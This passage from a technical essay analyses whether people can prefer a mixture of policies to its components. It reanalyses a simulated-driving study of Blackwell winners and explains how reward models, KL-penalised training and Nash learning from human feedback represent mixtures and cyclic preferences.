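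The first section's example of an outside rival has the same problem. A scored (0.9, 0.1) against the rival, B scored (0.1, 0.9), and each won only 30% of overall comparisons. The rival therefore beats A 70% of the time, with a score vector of (0.1, 0.9). B has the same score vector against the rival but wins only 30% of the time. People could still have such preferences, but no single rule could derive them from score vectors.

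In the model of levels with the linear link, the blend's score vector against B is (0.675, 0.325), and so is A's against the blend. Yet under the product rule, the blend is worth more than B, while A is worth less than the blend. Moving from B to the blend raises comfort from a very low level, and moving from the blend to A raises it by the same amount from a tolerable level. Passengers may value the first improvement more, but the comfort scores depend only on the size of the improvement, not on where it occurs on the scale.

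This weakens the case for asking people to compare options on separate criteria. If passengers like R because its comfort and speed are both acceptable, it is not enough to ask which car is more comfortable and which is faster. One would have to ask how comfortable and how fast each car is, or whether its comfort and speed are acceptable.

It also means that a Blackwell winner, though closest to the target set, may not win overall comparisons. In the earlier example of two totally opposed options, the even mixture was the only Blackwell winner. If overall verdicts depend only on score vectors, that mixture can't win a majority against both options. At best it beats one and loses to the other, or ties with both.

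### How an uneven mixture can

The restriction applies only to even mixtures. To see this, take another new example, with speed listed first. B scores (0.9, 0.1) against A, and the rule for overall verdicts is

f(z) = ½ + 2(z₁ − ½)³ + 0.1(z₂ − ½)

This rule is legitimate because a higher score on either criterion never lowers the overall probability, the probability always stays between 0.2 and 0.8, and swapping the two options turns f into 1 − f. Because of the cube, small differences in the speed score barely affect the probability and large ones affect it a lot, while differences in the comfort score affect it in proportion to their size.

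Under this rule B beats A with probability 0.588. Now consider the mixture ¼A + ¾B. By linearity on each criterion, its score vector is (0.8, 0.2) against A and (0.4, 0.6) against B. The overall probabilities are

- against A: ½ + 2 × 0.3³ − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.524
- against B: ½ − 2 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.508

So the mixture beats both of its components, which linear overall preferences would rule out. Compared with B, it is only a little slower, which hardly matters under this rule, and it is somewhat more comfortable. Compared with A, it is still much faster. Other weights give:

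| Weight on A | Probability of beating A | Probability of beating B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.588 | 0.500 |
| ¼ | 0.524 | 0.508 |
| ½ | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| ¾ | 0.492 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.412 |

A mixture beats both policies if its weight on A is above 0 and below about 0.44. At even weights, the two probabilities add up to one, as they must.

The example works because the rule resolves the conflict between speed and comfort differently depending on its size. Speed decides the comparison when B's lead on speed and its deficit on comfort are both large, but comfort decides it when both are small. If verdicts depend only on score vectors, a mixture can beat both its components only through a reversal of this kind. A weighted sum cannot produce such a reversal, because halving all the differences halves the overall lead without changing its sign.

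So linear preferences on each criterion are logically compatible with non-linear overall preferences, even if the score vectors contain everything that matters. But the passengers in this example prefer the mixture because they don't care much about small differences in speed, not because it is acceptable on both criteria. The margins are also small, and it would take thousands of comparisons to tell 0.508 from an even split with any confidence.

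### Do people like randomising?

People could also prefer a lottery to both its components because they value the randomisation itself. Economists have studied this mostly with gambles for money. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same questions several times, in some cases three times in a row after telling them the questions would be repeated. Someone who changes their answer partway through such a series may be using the repetition to randomise.

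Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between gambles, repeating some questions three times in a row. One question offered a choice between a gamble paying 38 tokens with probability ¾ and 77 otherwise, and one paying 16 or 94 with equal probability. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. Only one randomly chosen decision counted towards the payment for these questions, so nobody could gain by diversifying their choices. Even so, 71% of subjects gave different answers to at least one question when it was asked three times in a row, almost always a hard question where neither gamble was clearly better.

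In another part of the experiment, subjects could pay one token to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Most of those who had varied their answers to consecutive questions said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically mentioning hedging or diversification. When the researchers repeated one question with stakes ten times as high, half of the subjects still varied their answers.

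One explanation closely resembles Bhatia and colleagues' account of R. In a model that Agranov and Ortoleva take from Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors, a person has several utility functions and values each gamble by the one that gives it the lowest cash equivalent. If two gambles are each bad according to a different utility function, a mixture of them may be tolerable according to both functions. With expected comfort and expected speed in place of the utilities, a coin toss between A and B would be worth 0.55, and each policy alone 0.20. A passenger who judged policies this way would prefer the coin toss to either policy, although every trip would still be bad in one respect.

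Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with different gambles and 109 students in Rome. When the repetitions were consecutive, subjects varied their answers in 27% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones. The 20% is surprising because the Los Angeles students hardly ever varied their answers to easy questions. The researchers found that the variation was explained by conflicts between prominent features of the gambles, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize, and not by difficulty. These conflicts resemble the one between comfort and speed.

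*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews similar results from other settings. In one study, about a third of the subjects randomised between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and another person. Only 6% randomised between money and a mug for themselves. In another study, 53% let a free coin toss decide. Early results also suggested that people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses, so passengers who think of collision risk as a possible loss may not welcome a coin toss that affects it.

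People who vary their answers don't necessarily prefer mixtures, however. Their tastes may fluctuate from one question to the next, and the 2017 experiment can't exclude this. In *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose mixtures of gambles directly, and many chose them in ways that expected utility rules out. But Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomise in every type of question, including those where one option is indisputably better, so at least some randomisation must be a mistake.

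Adeney's experiment is the most direct test because people had to compare a mixture with its own components. Participants first divided weight between two gambles to make the mixture they liked best. They then divided weight between that mixture and one of the original gambles. Those who had chosen the mixture because they preferred it to everything else available should have put all their weight on it in this second step.

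When participants mixed the gambles in the first part, Adeney counted their answer as consistent with a strict preference for mixtures if they put at least 90% of the weight on the mixture in the second part. Of these answers, 14.8% met the threshold, compared with the 18.2% expected if participants had chosen weights at random. The figure rose to 23.7% in a separate group who were told that one of the gambles in each question would be their earlier choice, so some participants may not have recognised their own mixtures.

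About three quarters of these answers fitted the alternative explanation, that people prefer one gamble but choose with some noise. This test is less demanding because it requires only that the gamble with more weight in the first part also gets more than half the weight against the mixture. Random weights would pass it about 60% of the time.

*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to mixtures, from an experiment with 2,102 participants. Participants were asked how large a gamble's prize would have to be for the gamble to be as good as a sure sum, and how large it would have to be for a mixture of the two to be as good as the sure sum. Suppose someone's answers are $40 for the gamble and $35 for the mixture, when the sure sum is $27. With a prize of $37, this person prefers the sure sum to the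 gamble and the mixture to both. The average answers were likewise lower for the mixture across a wide range of probabilities.

Noise is less of a problem here, because random errors in the stated amounts tend to average out. But every mixture in this experiment included a sure sum. McGranaghan and colleagues explain the results by saying that people want some chance of a larger prize, but that explanation may not apply to a coin toss between two driving styles. They also report that earlier research found both a liking for mixtures and a dislike of them.

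R can win a majority against both A and B if enough passengers have a taste for mixtures. Suppose 60% of passengers prefer A to B, nobody dislikes mixing, and everyone without a taste for it maximises expected utility. If a share m prefers R to both policies, and these passengers are split between A and B in the same proportion as the rest, R beats A with probability m + 0.40(1 − m). This is more than one half only if m exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. With a split of 52 to 48, 4% would be enough. In the part of Adeney's experiment without the reminder, 5.9% of all answers, including those that didn't mix the gambles at all, fitted a strict preference for mixtures. At that rate, R could beat both policies if passengers were split 52 to 48, but not if they were split 60 to 40.

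## What the driving study shows

The driving study that supplied the tables in the first section also tested the Blackwell winner. Bhatia and colleagues asked people to compare two mixtures with the single policies that went into them. The answers show whether a mixture can beat the best single policy. They can also be used to check whether preferences on each criterion are linear, a check that Bhatia and colleagues did not report.

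### Five cars, three roads, six questions

Each of the five base policies steers a simulated car by planning six time steps ahead and choosing the actions with the highest reward. The reward adds up nine features, such as the car's speed and its closeness to other objects, and the weights on these features give each policy its style:

| Policy | What its designers programmed it to do |
|---|---|
| A | Keep to the right-hand lane and move forward slowly |
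| B | Keep to the left-hand lane and go as fast as possible |
| C | Drive conservatively and avoid collisions |
| D | Move towards other cars and obstacles |
| E | Keep to the centre lane and get ahead of other cars when it can |

(The letters are the study's own. B, C and E are the fast, cautious and opportunistic policies of the first section, and A and B have nothing to do with the comfort and speed policies of the invented examples.)

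Every policy drove on an empty road for 20 time steps, on a road with traffic cones for 80, and among other cars for 80. Raters on Mechanical Turk watched short overhead animations of two policies at a time. The 2021 version of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues shows that the raters then answered the overall question and the five narrower ones listed in the first section, and could not declare a tie.

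In the first phase, 50 raters compared all ten pairs of policies. C won overall, beating A with 75% of the choices, B with 70%, E with 61% and D with 57%. E, D and B were nearly tied behind C, and A came last.

The published shares don't quite fit 50 raters. If 50 people answer a question, every share is a multiple of 0.02, but the table contains many entries like 0.25 and 0.39. All of them fit 44 raters, so perhaps six people's answers are missing. With 44 raters, a single share has a standard error of about 0.075.

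The answers about single criteria also look rough. D's designers programmed it to move towards obstacles, yet raters split evenly on whether D or E had the lower collision risk, and 45% thought D was safer than the cautious policy C. Either D's movement towards obstacles hardly showed in the animations, or people found it hard to judge the risk from an overhead view.

### How the target sets produced the mixtures

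For each of the two target sets they had fixed in advance, Bhatia and colleagues calculated a Blackwell winner from the first-phase answers, using the maximum norm:

| Weight on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, for the first target | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| R2, for the second target | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The second target requires a score of at least 0.25 on every criterion, and a total of at least 0.90 for low aggression and low collision risk. C is too slow, since only 11% of raters thought it quicker than B. E is quick enough, but its scores against C for low aggression and low collision risk total only 0.86. If we mix only C and E and average their scores on each criterion, the mixture meets the target when C's weight is between about 0.29 and 0.33. R2 is such a mixture, with very small weights on the other three policies.

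The first target is much easier to meet. E meets it without any mixing, so E is a Blackwell winner for this target and R1 is only one of many others. The optimisation software happened to return R1, a mixture of all five policies, so the result for R1 is a poor guide to the target itself. Choosing E instead would not have made the target look better, though, because the first group of raters had already preferred C to E.

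The competing methods all recommended C. It was the von Neumann winner of the overall comparisons, and it won under nine weighted sums of the criteria. One set of weights averaged the raters' own statements of how much each criterion mattered, and two came from regressions of the overall answers on the criteria. Bhatia and colleagues fixed the other six in advance.

None of the six weightings gave quickness more than 0.30. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, C loses to B once quickness reaches about 0.33. So C's success under all six weightings partly reflects which ones the study tried.

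### R2 won and R1 lost

In the second phase, 41 raters compared R1 and R2 with each of the five base policies. A mixed car drew a new policy every 18 time steps. On the empty road, one draw covered almost the whole drive, so raters saw something close to a single draw. The drives on the other two roads were longer and contained five draws each, so raters saw a blend of policies over time. The instructions told them that some cars behaved randomly, but nobody was offered a lottery with stated odds.

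The overall answers were:

| Rival | Share choosing R1 over it | Share choosing R2 over it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.51 |

Of the 41 raters, 27 preferred R2 to C, the policy that every other method had recommended. If people were evenly split, the probability that 14 or fewer of the 41 would choose C is 0.0298. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that this supported both of their hypotheses. One was that the Blackwell winner for some target set beats the von Neumann winner. The other was that Blackwell winners for target sets fixed in advance beat the weighted sums.

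The result for R1 counts against the second hypothesis. R1's target was also fixed in advance, and only 12 raters preferred it to C. By the same kind of test, a result at least that bad would have a probability of about 0.006 if people were evenly split. The study's evidence that R1 is worse than C is therefore stronger than its evidence that R2 is better than C.

One success is enough to support the first hypothesis, but Bhatia and colleagues had two chances to get one. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A result of this strength needs repeating whichever side of the limit it falls on.

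I think the recordings are a bigger worry than the correction. Bhatia and colleagues ran each mixture five times on each road, and the raters judged recordings of those runs. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of raters but not in the car's behavior. For instance, about one in nine of R2's longer drives would consist entirely of E, and others would contain C two or three times. If the recorded drives happened to make R2 look better than it is, having more raters watch them wouldn't correct the error.

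The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues liked the theory more than the experiment. They called the study small, and one pointed out that its result depends on the choice of target set, which the contrast between R1 and R2 supports. Another suspected that some criteria measured nearly the same thing. The data support this suspicion. On nine of the ten pairs of base policies, the shares for "less aggressive" and "more conservative" differ by no more than 0.07, which is within the sampling error of either. In the summary of the reviews, Bhatia and colleagues were encouraged to strengthen the empirical analysis, but the 2021 version reports the same data.

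### What averaging predicts

The study compared the base policies with each other and with the mixtures, so we can check the mixtures' scores against the averages that linearity predicts. We did the calculations from here on ourselves, using the published table, so rounding may change the second decimal.

For R2 against C overall, the prediction is

0.01 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.43 + 0.65 × 0.39 = 0.42

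The observed share was 0.66. The same calculation for every question gives:

| Score against C | R2 predicted | R2 observed | R1 predicted | R1 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| More predictable | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Quicker | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| More conservative | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Lower collision risk | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
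| Overall | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The prediction and the observation both have sampling error, so each gap between them has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09. R2's overall score is 0.24 above the prediction, or about 2.6 standard errors. On its own, this would be fair evidence against linear overall preferences.

But the gaps on some criteria are larger. On conservativeness R2 scores 0.27 above the prediction and R1 scores 0.25 below it. R1's score on quickness is 0.29 too high, which is about 3.5 standard errors. Bhatia and colleagues assumed linearity on precisely these questions. (The large gaps on aggressiveness shouldn't count as separate evidence, since raters seem to have treated that question as nearly the same as conservativeness.)

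The result for quickness may have a simple explanation. Suppose C, D and E all drive at speed 1, while A drives at 0.8 and B at 2. A car that divides its time among them in R1's proportions has an average speed of 1.13, so a rater who watches carefully will always judge it quicker than C, D and E. Averaging the comparisons for the individual styles would give it only a modest score, because most of the time it drives in a style no quicker than C's. The previous section raised this difficulty about blends, and here it arises on a criterion where linearity might have seemed safest.

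R2's score on conservativeness is harder to explain. Raters found R2 more conservative than C by 71 to 29, and C more conservative than E by 59 to 41. Yet they found E more conservative than R2 by 61 to 39. A blend of C and E with a level of caution between theirs would be less cautious than C and more cautious than E, but raters judged R2 the opposite way in both comparisons. Some of this discrepancy may come from the particular recordings, or from the change of raters between the phases, rather than from how people judge mixtures.

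### Could the change of raters explain the gaps?

Bhatia and colleagues could not guarantee that the same people would take part in both phases. They limited both to people in the United States and started them at the same time on the same day of the week, but the second group might still have had different tastes. This affects the predictions, which rely on the first group's answers, but not R2's victory over C, since the second group compared the two directly.

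The comparison between E and C matters most because R2 is mostly E, but the study did not repeat it in the second phase. For averaging to produce R2's 0.66, the second group would have had to prefer E to C about 75% of the time, whereas only 39% of the first group did. R1 also contains a good deal of E, so it should then have scored about 0.52 against C, but it scored 0.29. A changed opinion of E alone therefore cannot explain both results, though changed opinions of several policies, combined with sampling error, might.

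The same explanation fails for R1's quickness. Even if everyone in the second group had thought E quicker than C, averaging would give R1 only 0.66 against C, compared with the observed 0.76.

A better check uses the second phase alone. As shown earlier, linearity implies that a mixture's win rates against its own components, weighted by their shares of the mixture, average one half. This holds whatever the raters think of the components, so we no longer need the first group. For R1 on quickness, the average is

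0.09 × 0.73 + 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.15 × 0.78 + 0.31 × 0.76 = 0.68

The averages for all the questions are:

| Weighted average against own components | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| More predictable | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Quicker | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| More conservative | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Lower collision risk | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Overall | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The standard errors of these numbers depend on how closely each rater's answers are related. Someone who thinks R1 is quicker than C will probably also think it quicker than D, so five answers from one person contain less information than five from different people. The published table doesn't show individual answers, but we can calculate the two extremes. If a rater's five answers are unrelated, the standard error for R1 on quickness is about 0.03. If they are as closely related as the published shares allow, it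 is about 0.06.

The figure of 0.68 is therefore between 3 and 5.5 standard errors from one half. One of the table's twelve entries might stand out by luck, but even at 3 standard errors, a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests leaves a p-value of roughly 0.03. R1's 0.35 on conservativeness is 2.6 to 4.6 standard errors from one half, so it remains significant after the correction only if each rater's answers were not too closely related.

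The overall figures are much less striking. R2's 0.56 is about one standard error above one half, and R1's 0.47 is less than one below. R2 beat or tied each of its components, which could not happen if preferences were linear, but it beat E by only one vote, 21 to 20. E makes up nearly two thirds of R2, so that near-tie has most of the weight in the average.

In this check, linearity clearly fails on at least one criterion but does not clearly fail for overall preferences. The comparison with the first phase suggests that linearity fails overall, but also that it fails by just as much on the individual criteria. Neither result fits the explanation that people average on each criterion and depart from averaging only when they combine them.

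R2 scored at least 0.51 on predictability against every base policy, a small surprise for a car that keeps changing its style. R2 puts 0.65 of its weight on E, so it may not have changed style often enough for people to mind. R1, which changes more, did worse than its components on average, though sampling error could explain the difference.

### A target met on paper and missed on the road

These failures matter for choosing a policy because a Blackwell winner is calculated from comparisons of unmixed options, assuming that preferences on each criterion are linear. By that calculation, R1 met its target against every rival. When people rated R1 directly, it scored 0.20 against C on conservativeness, below the target of 0.30. It also fell short against C on aggressiveness and collision risk, and against E on aggressiveness and conservativeness. Its actual distance from the target was therefore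 about 0.10 instead of zero. Policy E, which is unmixed, met the target in the first phase.

R2 came very close to its target, missing only on quickness against B, where it scored 0.24 and needed 0.25. One more vote would have been enough. But its scores against C were far from what averaging predicted on four of the five criteria, so it may have been luck that nearly all the errors were in the right direction.

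The study gives some support to the Blackwell winner as a way of finding promising mixtures, but much less to Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of its success. They used the separate criteria to find a car that people seem to have liked better than C. A designer could do the same without assuming that preferences are linear on any criterion. The designer would use a target set to propose a mixture, then ask people to rate that mixture before deploying it. This requires extra comparisons, but only for the few mixtures that the target set proposes.

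### Later tests

A limited search found no replication of the study with human raters. The closest follow-up is by Zhang and colleagues, whose main experiments used language models as judges. They had a judge compare pairs of trained models on each item of a checklist, using responses to 500 held-out prompts. The model trained with their version of the Blackwell winner beat one trained on a weighted sum of the items roughly two thirds of the time.

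That result is relevant to whether the method is useful, but it can't test linearity, because the judge compared single responses and the win rate is just an average of those comparisons.

### An experiment that could decide

A test of whether overall preferences are linear would have to distinguish whether people are judging a single draw, a lottery or a blend over time. The following design would do this with two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast, and an even mixture of the two.

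A study could assign raters at random to three groups. In the first group, a separate coin toss for each comparison would pick one of two policies for a whole drive, and the rater would compare that drive with a drive by one of the two policies. Raters in the second group would watch both policies, then choose either one of them or a coin toss between them, before the coin is tossed. They would then sit through the resulting drive in a simulator, so that their choice has consequences. The third group would watch a car that switches between the two styles during every drive. All raters would compare the mixture with each of its components on comfort, on speed and overall, and would also compare the components with each other.

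The main measure is the average of the mixture's win rates against its two components, which linearity sets at one half. The possible results would mean different things:

| Where the average departs from one half | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Single draws, on any question | A fault in the experiment, since linearity is guaranteed here |
| Lotteries, overall | A taste for randomising, or a dislike of it |
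| Blends, on comfort or speed as well as overall | People treat the blend as a new option, and its scores can't be calculated from its components |
| Blends, overall only | The pattern that Bhatia and colleagues assumed |

The first group would catch problems such as unrepresentative recordings, even though we know the answer in advance. The experiment also needs many recordings of each car, chosen at random for each rater. With only five per road, a departure from one half could again come from what the cars happened to do in those recordings.

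The groups would have to be much larger than 41. If the true departure is 0.06, about the size of R2's overall figure, each group needs about 550 raters for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. This assumes that people tend to give the same answer in both comparisons; if their two answers are unrelated, half as many raters are enough. The researchers should also name the mixture and the main question in advance, to avoid disputes about corrections afterwards.

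Two additions to the study would test the explanation more directly: asking people whether each car's comfort and speed are acceptable, which comparisons can't reveal, and including an uneven mixture, with three quarters of the weight on one policy. As the previous section showed, if criteria are linear and overall verdicts depend only on the score vectors, an even mixture can never beat both of its components, but an uneven one can. If the even mixture beat both policies while its comfort and speed scores stayed linear, people would have to be using something the score vectors leave out, and their answers about what is acceptable might show what it is.

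## What a reward model can and cannot represent

Developers who train a chatbot with a reward model rarely ask anyone to judge a mixture. Even if an experiment showed that people prefer some mixture to each of its components, this kind of training could not use the finding, because of how it scores policies.

### Why some single response is always best

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and r(y) the reward for that response. The expected reward is

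J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y)

J(π) is linear in the weights π(y). Because it is a weighted average of the responses' rewards, it can't exceed the highest reward of any single response. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses this step in a proof about utilities that are linear in features, but the step holds wherever the rewards come from, including a neural network of any size.

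A mixture can match the best single response only if every response in it earns the top reward. If the comfort policy and the speed policy both earn 2, so does every mixture of them. A reward can therefore rank the even mixture R equal to the two policies, but not above both.

Tied rewards don't produce variety in practice either. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained policies often settle on a few courses of action even when many others earn the same or nearly the same reward. Expected reward doesn't penalize this, because it is the same however the policy divides probability among tied responses.

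A policy can have a higher expected reward than a rival and still lose more than half of its comparisons with it. Suppose a policy gives a response with score 10 in 40% of cases and a response with score 0 otherwise, while its rival always gives a response with score 2. The policy's expected reward is 4, twice the rival's, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only 0.4 × 0.9997 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.47 of comparisons. This conflict disappears if the developer can choose any policy, because always giving the response with score 10 is best on both measures. It matters when a constraint rules out that policy.

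### The randomness that a KL penalty adds

Usually something does. Developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy π₀, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then aims to maximise J(π) − β KL(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

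π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by setting derivatives to zero. A shorter proof uses an identity from *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

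J(π) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π\*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

So here a random policy is strictly better than any single response, which looks like an exception to the rule. To see where the randomness comes from, suppose that the reference policy gives answer A with probability 0.80 and answer B with probability 0.20:

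| B's reward minus A's | β | Weight on B in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9998 |

The policy keeps the reference policy's 80–20 split when the rewards are equal, and β determines how far the split moves when they differ. The calculation does not use anyone's opinion of any mixture of A and B.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse onto a few responses. The guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. If one response's reward is 10β lower than another's, its probability relative to the other's is about 1/22,000 of what it was under the reference policy.

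A developer could also choose rewards that produce the mixture they want. With β = 1, the best policy in the example is an even mixture of A and B if B's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference implies that 80% of people prefer B to A. If people are evenly divided, the developer has to use a false reward to get the mixture, and a different reference policy would require a different reward. KL-penalised training can therefore produce almost any mixture, but the reward does not represent a preference for that mixture.

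### A missing feature and a missing kind of data

People's preferences can be non-linear in two ways, and a reward model can represent only the first, in which a person combines a single answer's scores non-linearly. For example, the reader in the section on axioms multiplied the scores for accuracy and readability, because they found an answer useless if it lacked either. That product depends only on one answer's scores, so a reward can equal it, and the reader's choices between single answers reveal it.

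A reward that only adds a score for accuracy to a score for readability can't represent a preference that depends on having both qualities together. That requires an extra feature for the combination, or a network that can learn one.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when a reward is linear in fixed features, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank one response above another that everyone prefers to it. Their construction starts with responses a, b and c, whose two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose that two thirds of people rank them a, b, c and the rest c, b, a. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.94, 0.47 and 0, and a linear reward produces them with a weight of 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second.

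Now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, and everyone prefers it to c. The fitted reward gives the second feature almost no weight, so it scores the copy lower than c. Weights that corrected this would fit the other pairs worse and would barely improve the fit on this one, because c and its copy are so similar that their rewards hardly differ either way. Ge and colleagues report earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry fitting avoids this mistake when each response can have any reward.

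No feature of single responses can capture a preference about distributions of responses. Two groups of users could agree about every pair of single responses, even though one group wants a chatbot to vary its responses and the other wants the same response every time. Any method that learns only from comparisons of single responses will train the same policy for both groups.

Comparing sets of answers would tell them apart. Suppose that a writer asks a chatbot for a plot idea twice. Idea A is worth 1 and idea B is worth 0.8, and the writer values a pair of ideas at their average worth, plus 0.5 if they are different. If the chatbot gives A with probability q each time, independently, the expected value is

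0.8 + 0.2q + 0.5 × 2q(1 − q)

because the chance of getting two different ideas is 2q(1 − q). This is 1.00 if the chatbot always gives A, but it reaches 1.16 at q = 0.6. The value is not linear in q, and no reward on single ideas could reproduce it.

A reward on pairs of ideas could represent the writer's preference, but then the first result applies to pairs. Expected reward is linear in the probability of each pair, so some single pair is best. Here it is one A and one B, with a reward of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. A chatbot that planned both answers together should give one of each every time, without randomising. The writer wants variety, and randomising is only a crude way to supply it. Someone who values the coin toss itself would still need a method based on comparisons of whole policies.

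Such data are slow to collect, because a judge who compares two policies by reading ten answers from each must read 20 answers to give one verdict. Some features of a policy, such as a rare but terrible answer, will also hardly ever appear in the sample.

### Nash learning: cycles allowed, averaging kept

A scalar reward also cannot represent cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these results requires a reward difference of ln 2, so the three differences would add up to 3 ln 2. But the differences around a cycle must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The model fits these preferences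 best by giving all three responses the same reward, which predicts an even split for each pair.

If the reward model's only input were a feature that the first and third responses share, it would have to give those two the same reward. Dong and colleagues therefore argue that richer features have a drawback as well as a benefit, because distinguishing more responses exposes more cycles. In their experiments with synthetic data and three real preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit. However, a reward model with richer features doesn't have to use the extra ones, so with unlimited data and perfect training the best fit can't get worse. The experimental result is more likely to reflect limited data or imperfect training than the cycles alone.

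In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the scalar reward with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival. "Nash" refers to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) equates the policy they seek with the von Neumann winner of the dueling-bandit literature.

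To show what the change achieves, Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, the overall preferences are:

| Probability that the row response beats the column response | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
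| Response 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| Response 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Response 3 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.50 |

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair scores response 1 slightly above the others because it has the highest average win rate. Maximising that reward means always giving response 1, which loses to response 2 by 65 to 35. Nash learning instead mixes the three responses with weights (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). If type 1 grows from 30% to 37% of the population and the other types shrink equally, the reward-maximising choice switches to response 2, while the mixture's weights change only a little.

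Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. In this example it is, but the mixture arises because the preferences form a cycle. Suppose instead that 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative and 49% prefer another. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning then always gives the first answer, as reward maximisation does, however large the minority is.

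Nash learning also treats preferences as linear in mixtures. Munos and colleagues define the preference between two policies as the average probability that a response drawn from the first is preferred to one drawn from the second. Later work, such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), writes this as π₁ᵀPπ₂, the averaging formula of the first section. Some single response is therefore still best against any fixed rival, and the mixture is useful only because the rival in the game can adapt. Under this formula, the mixture in the example ties with each of the three responses, so the method cannot represent a majority that prefers the mixture to all of them. The two groups who disagree only about variety would have the same preference model and get the same policy.

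### How Nash learning works, and how it compares with a reward

In the version for language models, both players also pay a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a penalty of strength τ, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(p(y, π\*)/τ)

where p(y, π\*) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π\* itself. This is the formula for KL-penalised reward training, with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate depends on the policy, so one can't simply calculate it once and then train.

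Munos and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which runs in rounds. In each round, it blends the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. It then calculates how often each response beats a response sampled from the blend, and increases the probability of those that win more often. In the simple case where the policy is a table of probabilities, its KL divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to bring this bound down to 0.1. Unlike many older methods, Nash-MD doesn't require storing and averaging all the earlier policies, because the last one is close to the equilibrium.

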